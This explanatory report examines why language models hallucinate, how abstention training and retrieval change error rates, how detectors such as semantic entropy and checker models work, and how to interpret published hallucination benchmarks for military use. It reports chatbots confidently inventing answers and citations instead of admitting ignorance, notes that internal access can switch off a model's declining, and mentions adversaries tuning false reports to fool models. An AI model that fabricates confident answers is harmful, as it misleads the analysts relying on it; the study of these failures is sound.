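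*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) attributes models' errors on questions about scientists to learned associations between a person and an institution, award or field, which can override a decisive condition in the question. In each question, a wrong candidate competed with the right one. Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, because every model hallucinated less when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. The rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2% for one version of GPT and from 34.2% to 17.4% for one version of Claude. The Karpathy error is consistent with learned associations, since the invented answer came from the field he is known for.

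How a developer uses the signal makes a large difference. In tests on little-known people, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found one group of models that often declined to answer and another that always produced a confident biography. But *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) points out that a rule blocking answers about unfamiliar names withholds more answers about obscure subjects, which are often the ones an intelligence analyst needs. The same paper shows that someone with access to a model's internal activity can stop the model from declining as easily as make it decline.

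### Training models to abstain

The simplest way to reduce guessing is to add examples of good refusals to the training data. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google did this for Gemma 2 and reported better factual accuracy. Reinforcement learning offers finer control, but only if admitting ignorance and giving a wrong answer earn different rewards.

A common form of reinforcement learning samples several responses to one question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) explains why this fails to teach a model to abstain when there are only two rewards. A false answer and "I don't know" both receive −1, so the algorithm does not favour the honest response. Adding a third reward of zero for abstaining ranks it above a false answer, so training can favour it.

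*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty for errors adjustable. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which would make abstaining the better choice when a model is less than 50% confident, and a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which would raise that threshold to about 99%. A defence ministry could in principle set a low penalty for drafting memos and a high one for identifying buildings. It would need either separate models or one that reliably follows a stated penalty, and the four models' negative scores on SimpleQA suggest that models did not yet do this dependably in early 2026.

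A fixed penalty for wrong answers can also train a model to abstain on questions it could have learned to answer. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and found that, early in training, many groups of responses contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scored higher in these groups, so the model abstained more and more. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, which gives the algorithm no signal for improving the model. The paper calls this the "abstention trap" and reports that it can prevent accuracy from improving or even lower it. Its own method adjusts rewards to what the model appears to know instead of keeping them fixed.

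*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining across several models and datasets, and found that this reward directly controlled how much accuracy the models lost in exchange for less hallucination.

Results for GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, show how accuracy scores can favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA without stating how answers would be scored. It answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When prompted to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. Abstaining therefore lost about six correct answers per hundred questions but prevented about 56 wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for almost any military purpose, but an accuracy score reflects only the lost correct answers. By that score, o4-mini did better than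 GPT-5-mini when scoring was not stated, with 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong.

GPT-5-mini abstained on some SimpleQA questions, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. SimpleQA mostly tests facts that are hard for models to recall, so the proportion would be lower in ordinary use, but users still can't assume an answer is reliable just because the model didn't say "I don't know".

Another approach is to let the model answer and train it to state accurately how likely the answer is to be right. One suitable training penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that states 30% will incur an average penalty of 0.21, while one that states 90% will incur 0.57. Overstating or understating the probability raises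 the average penalty.

A model can be well calibrated by giving every answer a confidence score equal to its overall accuracy, but that doesn't help an analyst decide which answers to check. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore also measures whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. If the scores passed both tests, an analyst could set a different threshold for each task and still see the answers that fall below it. The score would have to stay with the claim, because if the analyst copies the name of a ship's owner into a report without it, the next reader sees an ordinary statement of fact.

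## What search, citations and error detectors change

Retrieval means fetching documents or search results and putting them in the prompt so that the model answers from them. A model answering from memory can name a ship's owner only if training left the name in its weights, but with retrieval it can read the name in the ship's registry entry. Retrieval can supply facts that were never in the training text or have changed since. It also adds new sources of error, because the answer now depends on the search and the documents as well as the model.

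### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an analyst asks who owns a cargo ship. The software turns the question into a search query. Simple systems match keywords, while more complex ones convert texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and pick the documents closest to the question. The software then copies the best passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations that link its statements to the documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam.

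If the search finds nothing useful, perhaps because the query misspells the ship's name, the model should abstain, but early search tools rarely did. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight tools in February 2025 by asking each to identify 200 news articles from excerpts. An ordinary Google search found every article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and never declined to answer, and a beta version of Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time. These products are now old, but the tests show that giving a model a search engine does not ensure that it recognizes a failed search.

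A search can also return a real document that no longer applies. Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, answered a question with the "undue burden" standard from the abortion case *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A search that only matches text can't detect that a later ruling overruled an earlier one. Military regulations pose the same problem, since an old version may read much like its replacement. In June 2026 the War Department began moving data from GAMECHANGER, its policy search engine, into GenAI.mil, the portal that gives Pentagon personnel access to commercial chatbots. If the search selects an outdated policy, the chatbot's answer is likely to be outdated too.

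Sometimes the document a chatbot retrieves is false. In June 2025 a claim spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux responded that its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace, but the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had already published the claim. Chatbots then repeated it as fact, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard gives News.com.au a perfect score, so restricting the search to reputable outlets would not have prevented this error.

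A model can still misread an accurate source. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the summaries that Google's Gemini writes above search results. One stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A model can also combine two unrelated sources. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes what happened when users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Some replies attributed the damage to a real but unrelated Houthi missile attack on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport.

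Citations are the last point at which errors can enter. One of the Google summaries stated that Coachella tickets were available on the site AXS, which none of its cited pages mentioned. Sometimes the cited page does not exist. In the 2025 news tests, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. A model can invent a web address, just as it can invent a birthday, if it generates the address token by token instead of copying it from the search results.

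### Grok and the bricks

Grok's best-known retrieval error was a false news story about the basketball player Klay Thompson. On 16 April 2024, Thompson missed all ten of his shots for the Golden State Warriors in a loss to the Sacramento Kings. In basketball slang, a badly missed shot is a "brick". Grok was then writing news summaries from popular posts for X's trending section, which soon carried a story that Thompson had been accused of vandalizing several houses in Sacramento with bricks. The story also said that the authorities were investigating and that nobody had reported injuries. It was the fifth-highest trending story when Engadget published *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference*.

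The usual explanation is that Grok took the slang literally. Know Your Meme's *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal* (2024) reports that fans were copying and reposting a joke written as a victim's statement, in which bricks had damaged the writer's house, the sheriff had come, and the writer had named Thompson as the culprit. Read literally, many posts did report vandalism, and much of Grok's story matched them. Grok failed to recognize that the statement was a joke and that the repeated posts were copies of one text, not accounts from many witnesses. A checker that only compared the story with its sources might have approved most of it.

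The story carried a small-print warning to verify Grok's output. Fans sarcastically confirmed the story, which added more false claims to the network Grok was summarizing. Nieman Lab reported that the same trending section had also promoted the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles" when Iran had not attacked.

Grok later began answering users on X, and during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 many asked it whether footage was real. DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, compared Grok's 312 replies about one airport video. Before X displayed a correction written by users, 31% of the replies described the video as real footage of damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text in the video that wasn't there. Replies posted within the same minute sometimes contradicted each other. After the correction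 appeared, Grok cited it 67 times when rejecting the video, though a few replies still called the footage real.

Accurate reporting could also contribute to Grok's errors. It treated another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, as real, partly because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN were reporting real strikes. But DFRLab also examined more than 170 replies about a rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

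Similar errors continued in 2026. During the new war with Iran, Grok identified old footage of an Israeli strike in Gaza as recent footage from Tehran, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). The British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about circulating claims and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia and a fire in Glasgow as fires in Tel Aviv. Publishing a fact check often corrected the answers, but not always. Grok kept describing a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as genuine. In another case, it stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

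Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so its count can't be turned into an error rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of supplying the images or videos. If a model could not open a link, it never received the picture, so the test would not fairly measure its image recognition. The model should still have abstained.

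The strongest evidence in favor of search-equipped chatbots is a July 2026 experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access, including Grok, 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than ordinary search results. In this comparison, a chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically.

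These questions were easier than many that an intelligence analyst would face, because NewsGuard had already investigated every story. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those are the conditions in the first hours after a strike, so a chatbot that identifies month-old propaganda well may still be unreliable on propaganda published that morning.

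### What the Pentagon's chatbots search

When it launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, the War Department (2025) announced that the model was "web-grounded against Google Search to ensure outputs are reliable" and that this dramatically reduced the risk of hallucination, but it gave no measurements. Search may well prevent many errors that Gemini would make from memory, but it doesn't ensure reliability, because Google's AI Overviews also combine Gemini with Google Search and still make errors. The military version is a different product, so its error rate could be higher or lower than that of AI Overviews.

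The War Department promised that Grok would provide "real‑time global insights from the X platform" and "a decisive information advantage". Grok joined the portal on 31 August 2026, along with ChatGPT. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* quotes a list of features that includes reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable "playbooks", but not live data from X. Lopez quotes the same list for Pentagon News in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. It is therefore unclear whether military users received the promised live data.

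Live posts would have some value, since a witness may upload a video of an explosion before any news agency reports it. An analyst could use Grok to find the video and then establish where and when someone filmed it. Using Grok's summary as evidence that the explosion happened would be much riskier. ChatGPT's military version has what DefenseScoop calls an "Offline Search capability". It gives detailed citations, and users can refresh it as new information emerges. The offline material will lag behind events but contain fewer rumors from the last hour.

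### How much retrieval helps

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran an early test of commercial claims about retrieval. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and other legal publishers had made similar promises. The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to three legal research tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, so a low hallucination rate alone would have made it look more useful than it was.

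Xu and colleagues collected AI Overviews in March and April 2026 and split 7,491 of them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. This includes 2.7% that the pages contradicted, 1.4% on which they conflicted with one another, and 7.0% that they did not address. The 7.0% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers could not check social media pages and saw only the visible part of paywalled articles.

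In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found far weaker support when they submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. One summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

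The two studies differ too much for their results to show that AI Overviews got worse over the summer. About half of the queries in the spring study concerned sports, and many others concerned entertainment, whereas the health questions were often long and complicated. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked the pages attached to each statement. The two teams also used different software to judge support. But the health study is more worrying for a military reader, because 17.6% of summaries for high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

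Being supported by a source is also different from being true. Agnoli and colleagues graded the summaries against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between their accuracy and how well the cited pages supported them. A summary can faithfully repeat a page's errors, and a model can add a correct fact from memory that none of its sources contains. An unsupported claim is a problem for an analyst even if it is true, because the analyst can't use the citation to confirm it.

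### How errors add up

A report can have a high chance of containing an error even when each of its claims is very likely to be right. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 100 such claims, it falls to 13%. For a 95% chance that all 20 claims are right, each would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

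Errors are rarely independent. One bad document can cause several, which concentrates them in fewer reports. If each claim is 98% reliable, the chance that a 20-claim report has no errors could be anywhere from 60%, if no report contains more than one error, to 98%, if every report is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The average is 0.4 errors per report, however they cluster. The summaries that Xu and colleagues studied had about 13 claims each, of which an average of 1.4 were unsupported.

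Order also matters when an LLM works as an agent, carrying out a task in steps that each use the result of the one before. Suppose an agent must find a ship's owner, then the owner's other ships, then those ships' recent port calls. If it identifies the wrong owner, every later search can return accurate information about the wrong fleet, and the report would be useless even though all its citations support its claims.

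An agent can also check its work. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert quoted by NPR, asks chatbots to look at the evidence again and usually gets a better answer. A check that caught four out of five errors and left correct claims alone would raise reliability from 98% to 99.6% per claim. The chance that 20 claims are all correct would then rise from 67% to 92%, again assuming independent errors. A good error detector could therefore help more than a modest improvement in the model.

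### Asking again and comparing meanings

One way to detect guesses is to ask a model the same question several times. A model that has learned a fact will usually repeat it, while a guessing model may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Comparing the exact words would not work, because "the ship sailed on 4 May" and "departure was on the fourth of May" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning. The software collects, say, ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates:

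H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If eight agree and the other two share a different meaning, H is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The software flags or withholds an answer when H exceeds a chosen threshold. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings lists semantic entropy among the methods researchers use to detect hallucinations by measuring a model's uncertainty.

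The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA is a minimal version of this idea, with two answers instead of ten. With the safeguard, about 71% of the answers that Grok 4 still gave were right, up from 51% without it. In the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Asking more times would expose some of these as guesses that happened to match. But it would not expose a wrong answer that the model had learned thoroughly, such as a common misconception or the name of a brigade's former commander, because semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary and the model would keep giving the same one.

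Retrieval can enlarge this blind spot. If a search returns the same false article each time, the model may repeat its claim in all ten answers, which would make H zero. Comparing Grok's replies about the airport video would have revealed the problem, because they contradicted one another. The same test might have missed the error in the story about Thompson, since every attempt would have started from the same joke.

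### Looking inside the model or checking its claims

Another kind of detector uses the model's internal activity. Developers record this activity on questions whose answers they know, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize the patterns that accompany errors. A probe can work on a single answer, so it takes less computation than asking the model ten times. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial chatbot normally don't have.

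A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which examples it has to separate. The probe in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* did much worse with obscure names than with famous ones, and it detected familiarity rather than truth, so it could easily miss a false claim about a famous general. Even a probe trained on true and false answers may miss an error the model makes consistently, because a well-learned falsehood can produce much the same internal activity as a fact.

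A second model can check the answer instead. The software splits the answer into claims and has the checker judge whether the cited documents support each one. Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to check Gemini's summaries. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The researchers estimated overall accuracy at 95.6% after weighting each type of verdict by how often it occurred. The sample included only 20 verdicts of each type, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. Still, the result shows that a model with a record of factual errors can do well at comparing a claim with a text it has been given.

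HallOumi, a smaller open-source checker used by Agnoli and colleagues, matched human judgments on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, it flagged a statement that people considered supported. Such false alarms take up reviewers' time. If 5 of 100 claims are false, a checker that catches 80% of the false claims but also flags 10% of the true ones will flag about 14 claims, only 4 of them false, and miss one false claim. Reviewers may stop taking alarms seriously if they find that most are mistaken.

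Both of these checkers test whether a document supports a claim, so neither can catch a claim copied accurately from a false document. The software needs a separate record to catch that kind of error. Checking a ship's owner against an official registry can expose an error that the model repeats every time, because the registry doesn't depend on the model. But registries can be out of date, and the software may match the wrong ship if two have the same name. Many claims in intelligence work, such as a man's link to an armed group, aren't covered by any registry.

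Users of the Pentagon's portal can also try to check an answer by putting the same question to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, which Lopez describes as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Agreement among the three is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses, because models learn from much of the same text and may find the same web pages. Full Fact found that Grok, ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models all treated the fake picture of the human chain around the Iranian power plant as real. If each model were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only one question in a thousand, but shared errors would make this more common. Disagreement is more informative, because if the models name three different owners for a ship, at least two of them are wrong and the analyst knows to look for the registration.

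## How often models hallucinate and what the rates mean

Published hallucination rates for Grok range from 8% to 94%. The 94% figure comes from Columbia Journalism Review's test of identifying news articles, but Voronoi's *Ranked* charted it as Grok 3's overall hallucination rate. The 8% figure, which Elon Musk has cited, comes from Relum, a casino games aggregator. Both rates depend heavily on what the testers asked, whether the model could search or abstain, and what total they divided the errors by.

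### What the tests measure

The simplest tests consist of short factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. One is SimpleQA, on which Grok 4 answered about half the questions wrongly in February 2026. Another is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), software drafted 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, then removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model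 grades the answers.

The questions in Omniscience are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so a model that gets half of them wrong will do far better in everyday use. Omniscience is therefore useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how many errors an office will see in a week.

Other tests supply a document and check whether the model's output is faithful to it. Vectara, a company that sells search software, has models summarize documents and reports the share of summaries with unsupported content. CodingFleet, a software blog, lists rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on this test. Despite Opus 4.7's higher rate, the blog ranks it second among all models on Omniscience's overall score. Knowing facts and summarizing faithfully are different abilities, so a model that does well on one test may do worse on the other.

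Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test based on 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. SpaceXAI reports scores of 19.6% for Grok 4.7 and 6.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Harvey's benchmark, but doesn't specify whether its version of the test included this rule. The score also falls when a model leaves something out or reasons badly, so it can't be used to determine a hallucination rate.

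For long answers, testers can split the text into claims and check each one. Xu and colleagues did this with Google's AI summaries and found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. The share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim was almost certainly much higher.

### What an 88% rate means

Artificial Analysis reported an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and some readers took this to mean that the model was wrong nearly nine times in ten. Yet the same model had the best overall result on Omniscience, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. The confusion comes from the denominator. Jackson and colleagues define the rate as:

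hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the same definition. Right answers don't appear in the formula at all.

Given 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro would get about 53 right. It would answer 88% of the other 47, or about 41, wrongly, and would abstain or give a partially correct answer on the remaining six. It is therefore wrong on about 41% of all questions and roughly 44% of those it tries to answer.

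The rate describes what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer, not how often it fails. A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore have a worse rate than one that answers fewer correctly. Applying this formula to Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results would give Gemini 3 Pro a rate of over 90% and Claude Opus 4.5 a rate of about 48%, even though Gemini gave slightly fewer wrong answers and almost twice as many right ones. A model can also get a very low rate by answering almost no questions. According to Artificial Analysis, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard.

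Omniscience's overall score avoids some of these problems by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. But a model that abstains on every question scores zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero.

### Late 2026 figures for the leading models

The table uses two published numbers to work out how many questions each model got wrong. The "wrong" column, the share of right answers for GPT-6 Astra, and the hallucination rates for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or more. All rows but the last use the first edition of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others.

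| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53% | 41% | 88% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, new edition) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

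(The arithmetic is also useful for catching mistakes. One past version of the leaderboard from Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which is impossible given its other scores.)

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score on the new edition, at 67. About 87% of the answers it gives are correct, which is a strong result on questions chosen to be hard, but not enough for an officer who needs nine answers in ten to be correct.

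Google's latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate on the new edition, 4%, so they answer no more than about 4% of all questions wrongly. They also answer fewer correctly. The three highest overall scores, all from versions of Fable 5.2, are 64 or above, so Carbon can't have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right. Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least 13 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and at least 7 more wrong ones. Fable looks like the better choice for drafting a background note, but if misidentifying a ship's owner could lead to a boarding, Carbon may be the better choice despite giving fewer right answers.

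Grok has also done well on this measure. Grok 4.20, released in March 2026, set a record low of 22%, The Decoder reported, and a revised version later reached 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. No model at that time had an overall score above 33, which implies that the revised Grok answered at most about 43% of the questions correctly and between 10% and 17% wrongly, and that its low rate came more from declining to answer than from knowing the answers.

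Those figures are of little use for judging Grok now, because SpaceXAI has since released several new versions. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the technical documents that accompany those releases, have sections on hallucination. The company's announcement of Grok 4.7 compares the model with rivals on coding, engineering, legal, office and clinical tasks but does not give a hallucination rate. No version of Grok has one of the three lowest hallucination rates on the new edition of Omniscience.

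Successive models often differ mainly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 got 65.4% of the Omniscience questions right and Fable 5.1 got 67.2%. But Fable 5.1 also guessed more often when it didn't know, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the overall score didn't change. Anthropic describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

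### OpenAI's 4.2%

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% on its Omniscience benchmark. Both figures could be correct, because Omniscience uses very hard questions and leaves correct answers out of the denominator, while OpenAI's figure comes from an internal test.

OpenAI's figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rate went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then back to 4.2% by the next day. The rate for the predecessor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and test run, and that it had corrected the figures to reflect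 its best estimates. Variation of that size is reasonable for a score of around 60%, but more concerning for a rate of about 4%, because it could be a large share of the rate itself.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. The margin of error depends on that number. If OpenAI checked 1,000 independent answers, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. With 100 answers, the margin would be about 4 points, and the test could hardly distinguish a good model from a nearly perfect one. The announcement also reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so the ordinary product may do worse.

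Astra hallucinated less than its predecessor, Sol, on two quite different tests, so the improvement is more believable than the rates themselves. Astra's rate was about two-thirds lower on OpenAI's test and 45% lower on Omniscience, where Sol's rate was 92%.

### The 8% figure for Grok

Relum's December 2025 study compared ten chatbots for use at work. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's Grok records lowest hallucination rate in AI reliability study* gives hallucination rates of 8% for Grok, 14% for DeepSeek, 35% for ChatGPT and 38% for Gemini. Relum combined these rates with customer ratings, response consistency and downtime to give each chatbot a "reliability risk score" from 0 to 99, where higher is worse. Grok scored 6 and ChatGPT scored 99.

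The risk score is not a guide to factual accuracy, since a chatbot can be popular and always online and still invent facts such as a ship's owner. DeepSeek's hallucination rate was almost twice Grok's, but it got a better score (4 against 6), apparently because it had no downtime. ChatGPT scored worst even though Gemini's hallucination rate was higher.

The 8% is harder to judge because Teslarati's account omits the questions, sample size, grading method and model versions. The account also leaves unclear whether 8% is a share of answers, of claims or of questions the model failed to answer correctly. Magesh and colleagues found the same problem with legal software, whose marketing materials often left "hallucination" undefined. Without the number of questions, nobody can tell whether Grok's lead over DeepSeek was luck. If Relum asked each chatbot 100 questions, a gap between 8% and 14% could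 easily arise by chance, though a gap between 8% and 35% would be unlikely to.

PhoneArena's *Which popular AI chatbots hallucinate the most?* gives a similar ranking, with Grok behind DeepSeek. Its rates are 13% for Perplexity, 14% for DeepSeek, 15% for Grok, 30% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. In both lists, Grok hallucinates less than ChatGPT and Gemini. Omniscience offers some support for this, since Grok 4 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025.

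Grok may well have been less prone to hallucination than its two largest rivals, as the study found, but the study doesn't show that Grok is wrong 8% of the time in general. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions on Omniscience in November 2025 and 47% on SimpleQA three months later. A rate of 8% is plausible on easier questions or with a search engine, but an officer would need to know how easy the questions were before relying on that figure. The study also covered chatbots for ordinary workplaces, and its published results don't cover intelligence reports or targets.

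### The trend since 2024

Models have become much better at answering factual questions from memory. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in October 2024, its GPT-4o model got about 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong. In tests that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026, GPT-5 got 44% wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 28% wrong. The two sets of tests may have used somewhat different prompts, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 61% to 28% is large.

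Omniscience shows faster progress over a shorter period. On the first edition, the best overall score rose from 4.8 in the original paper to 13 with Gemini 3 Pro, 33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 44 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The highest share of correct answers rose from 39% to 67% in about ten months. Later scores are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis removed questions in October. Most models score lower on the new edition, so Fable 5.2's 79% probably understates its improvement over Fable 5.1.

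Hallucination rates are rarely tracked over long periods because the tests soon become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are now saturated within months, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. The 94% from the news test of early 2025 can't be compared with the 4% for Gemini 4 to measure improvement, because the two figures come from different tasks with different denominators.

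Hallucination rates on Omniscience have risen with some new models and fallen with others. OpenAI's rate rose from 81% with GPT-5 to 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% with Astra. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 50%, up 14 points from Opus 4.8, although its overall score improved by 7 points. Models are learning more facts, which leaves fewer questions they can get wrong. Whether they guess or decline to answer the remaining questions depends more on their makers' choices.

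### What public scores leave out

Omniscience covers six fields, none of them military. In the first results, the top models in those fields came from three different companies, so a ranking for law or medicine is a poor guide to which model would answer the most questions about air defence radars correctly.

Omniscience questions also have a single correct answer that appears in an authoritative publication, while military questions often have no published answer. For example, an analyst may ask where a certain battalion is today. If anyone knows, the answer is probably in a classified file that no commercial model saw in training.

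For such questions, the popular misreading of the 88% figure becomes roughly correct. A model that doesn't know the answers will get almost nothing right, so the denominator includes nearly every question, and the Omniscience rate becomes roughly the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. If Gemini 3 Pro guessed about battalions as readily as it guessed about coal coke, it would get about 88 out of 100 questions wrong. It might guess less often, because a question about a unit's position today is easier to recognize as unanswerable. But a famous regiment's name might trigger the same false familiarity as a well-known researcher's name. Only a test with such questions could settle this. Until then, a low hallucination rate is a better sign than high accuracy for a model that must answer them from memory.

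The armed forces can connect a model to classified documents, which makes tests of faithfulness more relevant. But field reports are full of abbreviations, and "CP" can mean a command post or a checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand acronyms to search efficiently, so unfamiliar vocabulary can spoil an answer before the model reads any documents.

In 2024, Daniel Ruiz and John Sell of the US Army's Research and Analysis Center described MilBench, which tests a model's knowledge of the Army with tasks based on doctrine and assessments. They built it because general models of the time did poorly on Army work, which they attributed to specialized vocabulary and jargon. MilBench can show that a model misunderstands a doctrinal term, but a good score wouldn't show how often the model adds false details when it summarizes twenty conflicting patrol reports.

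Most factual tests also do not measure how models handle deliberate deception. They take their answers from sources the testers trust, whereas an enemy will try to corrupt those sources. The NPR and NewsGuard experiment came closer by using real propaganda, but its stories had already been investigated and debunked. An enemy can also try many versions of a false report on commercial models and use the one that fools them most reliably, so a low average error rate on ordinary questions is little evidence that a model will withstand a deliberate attack.

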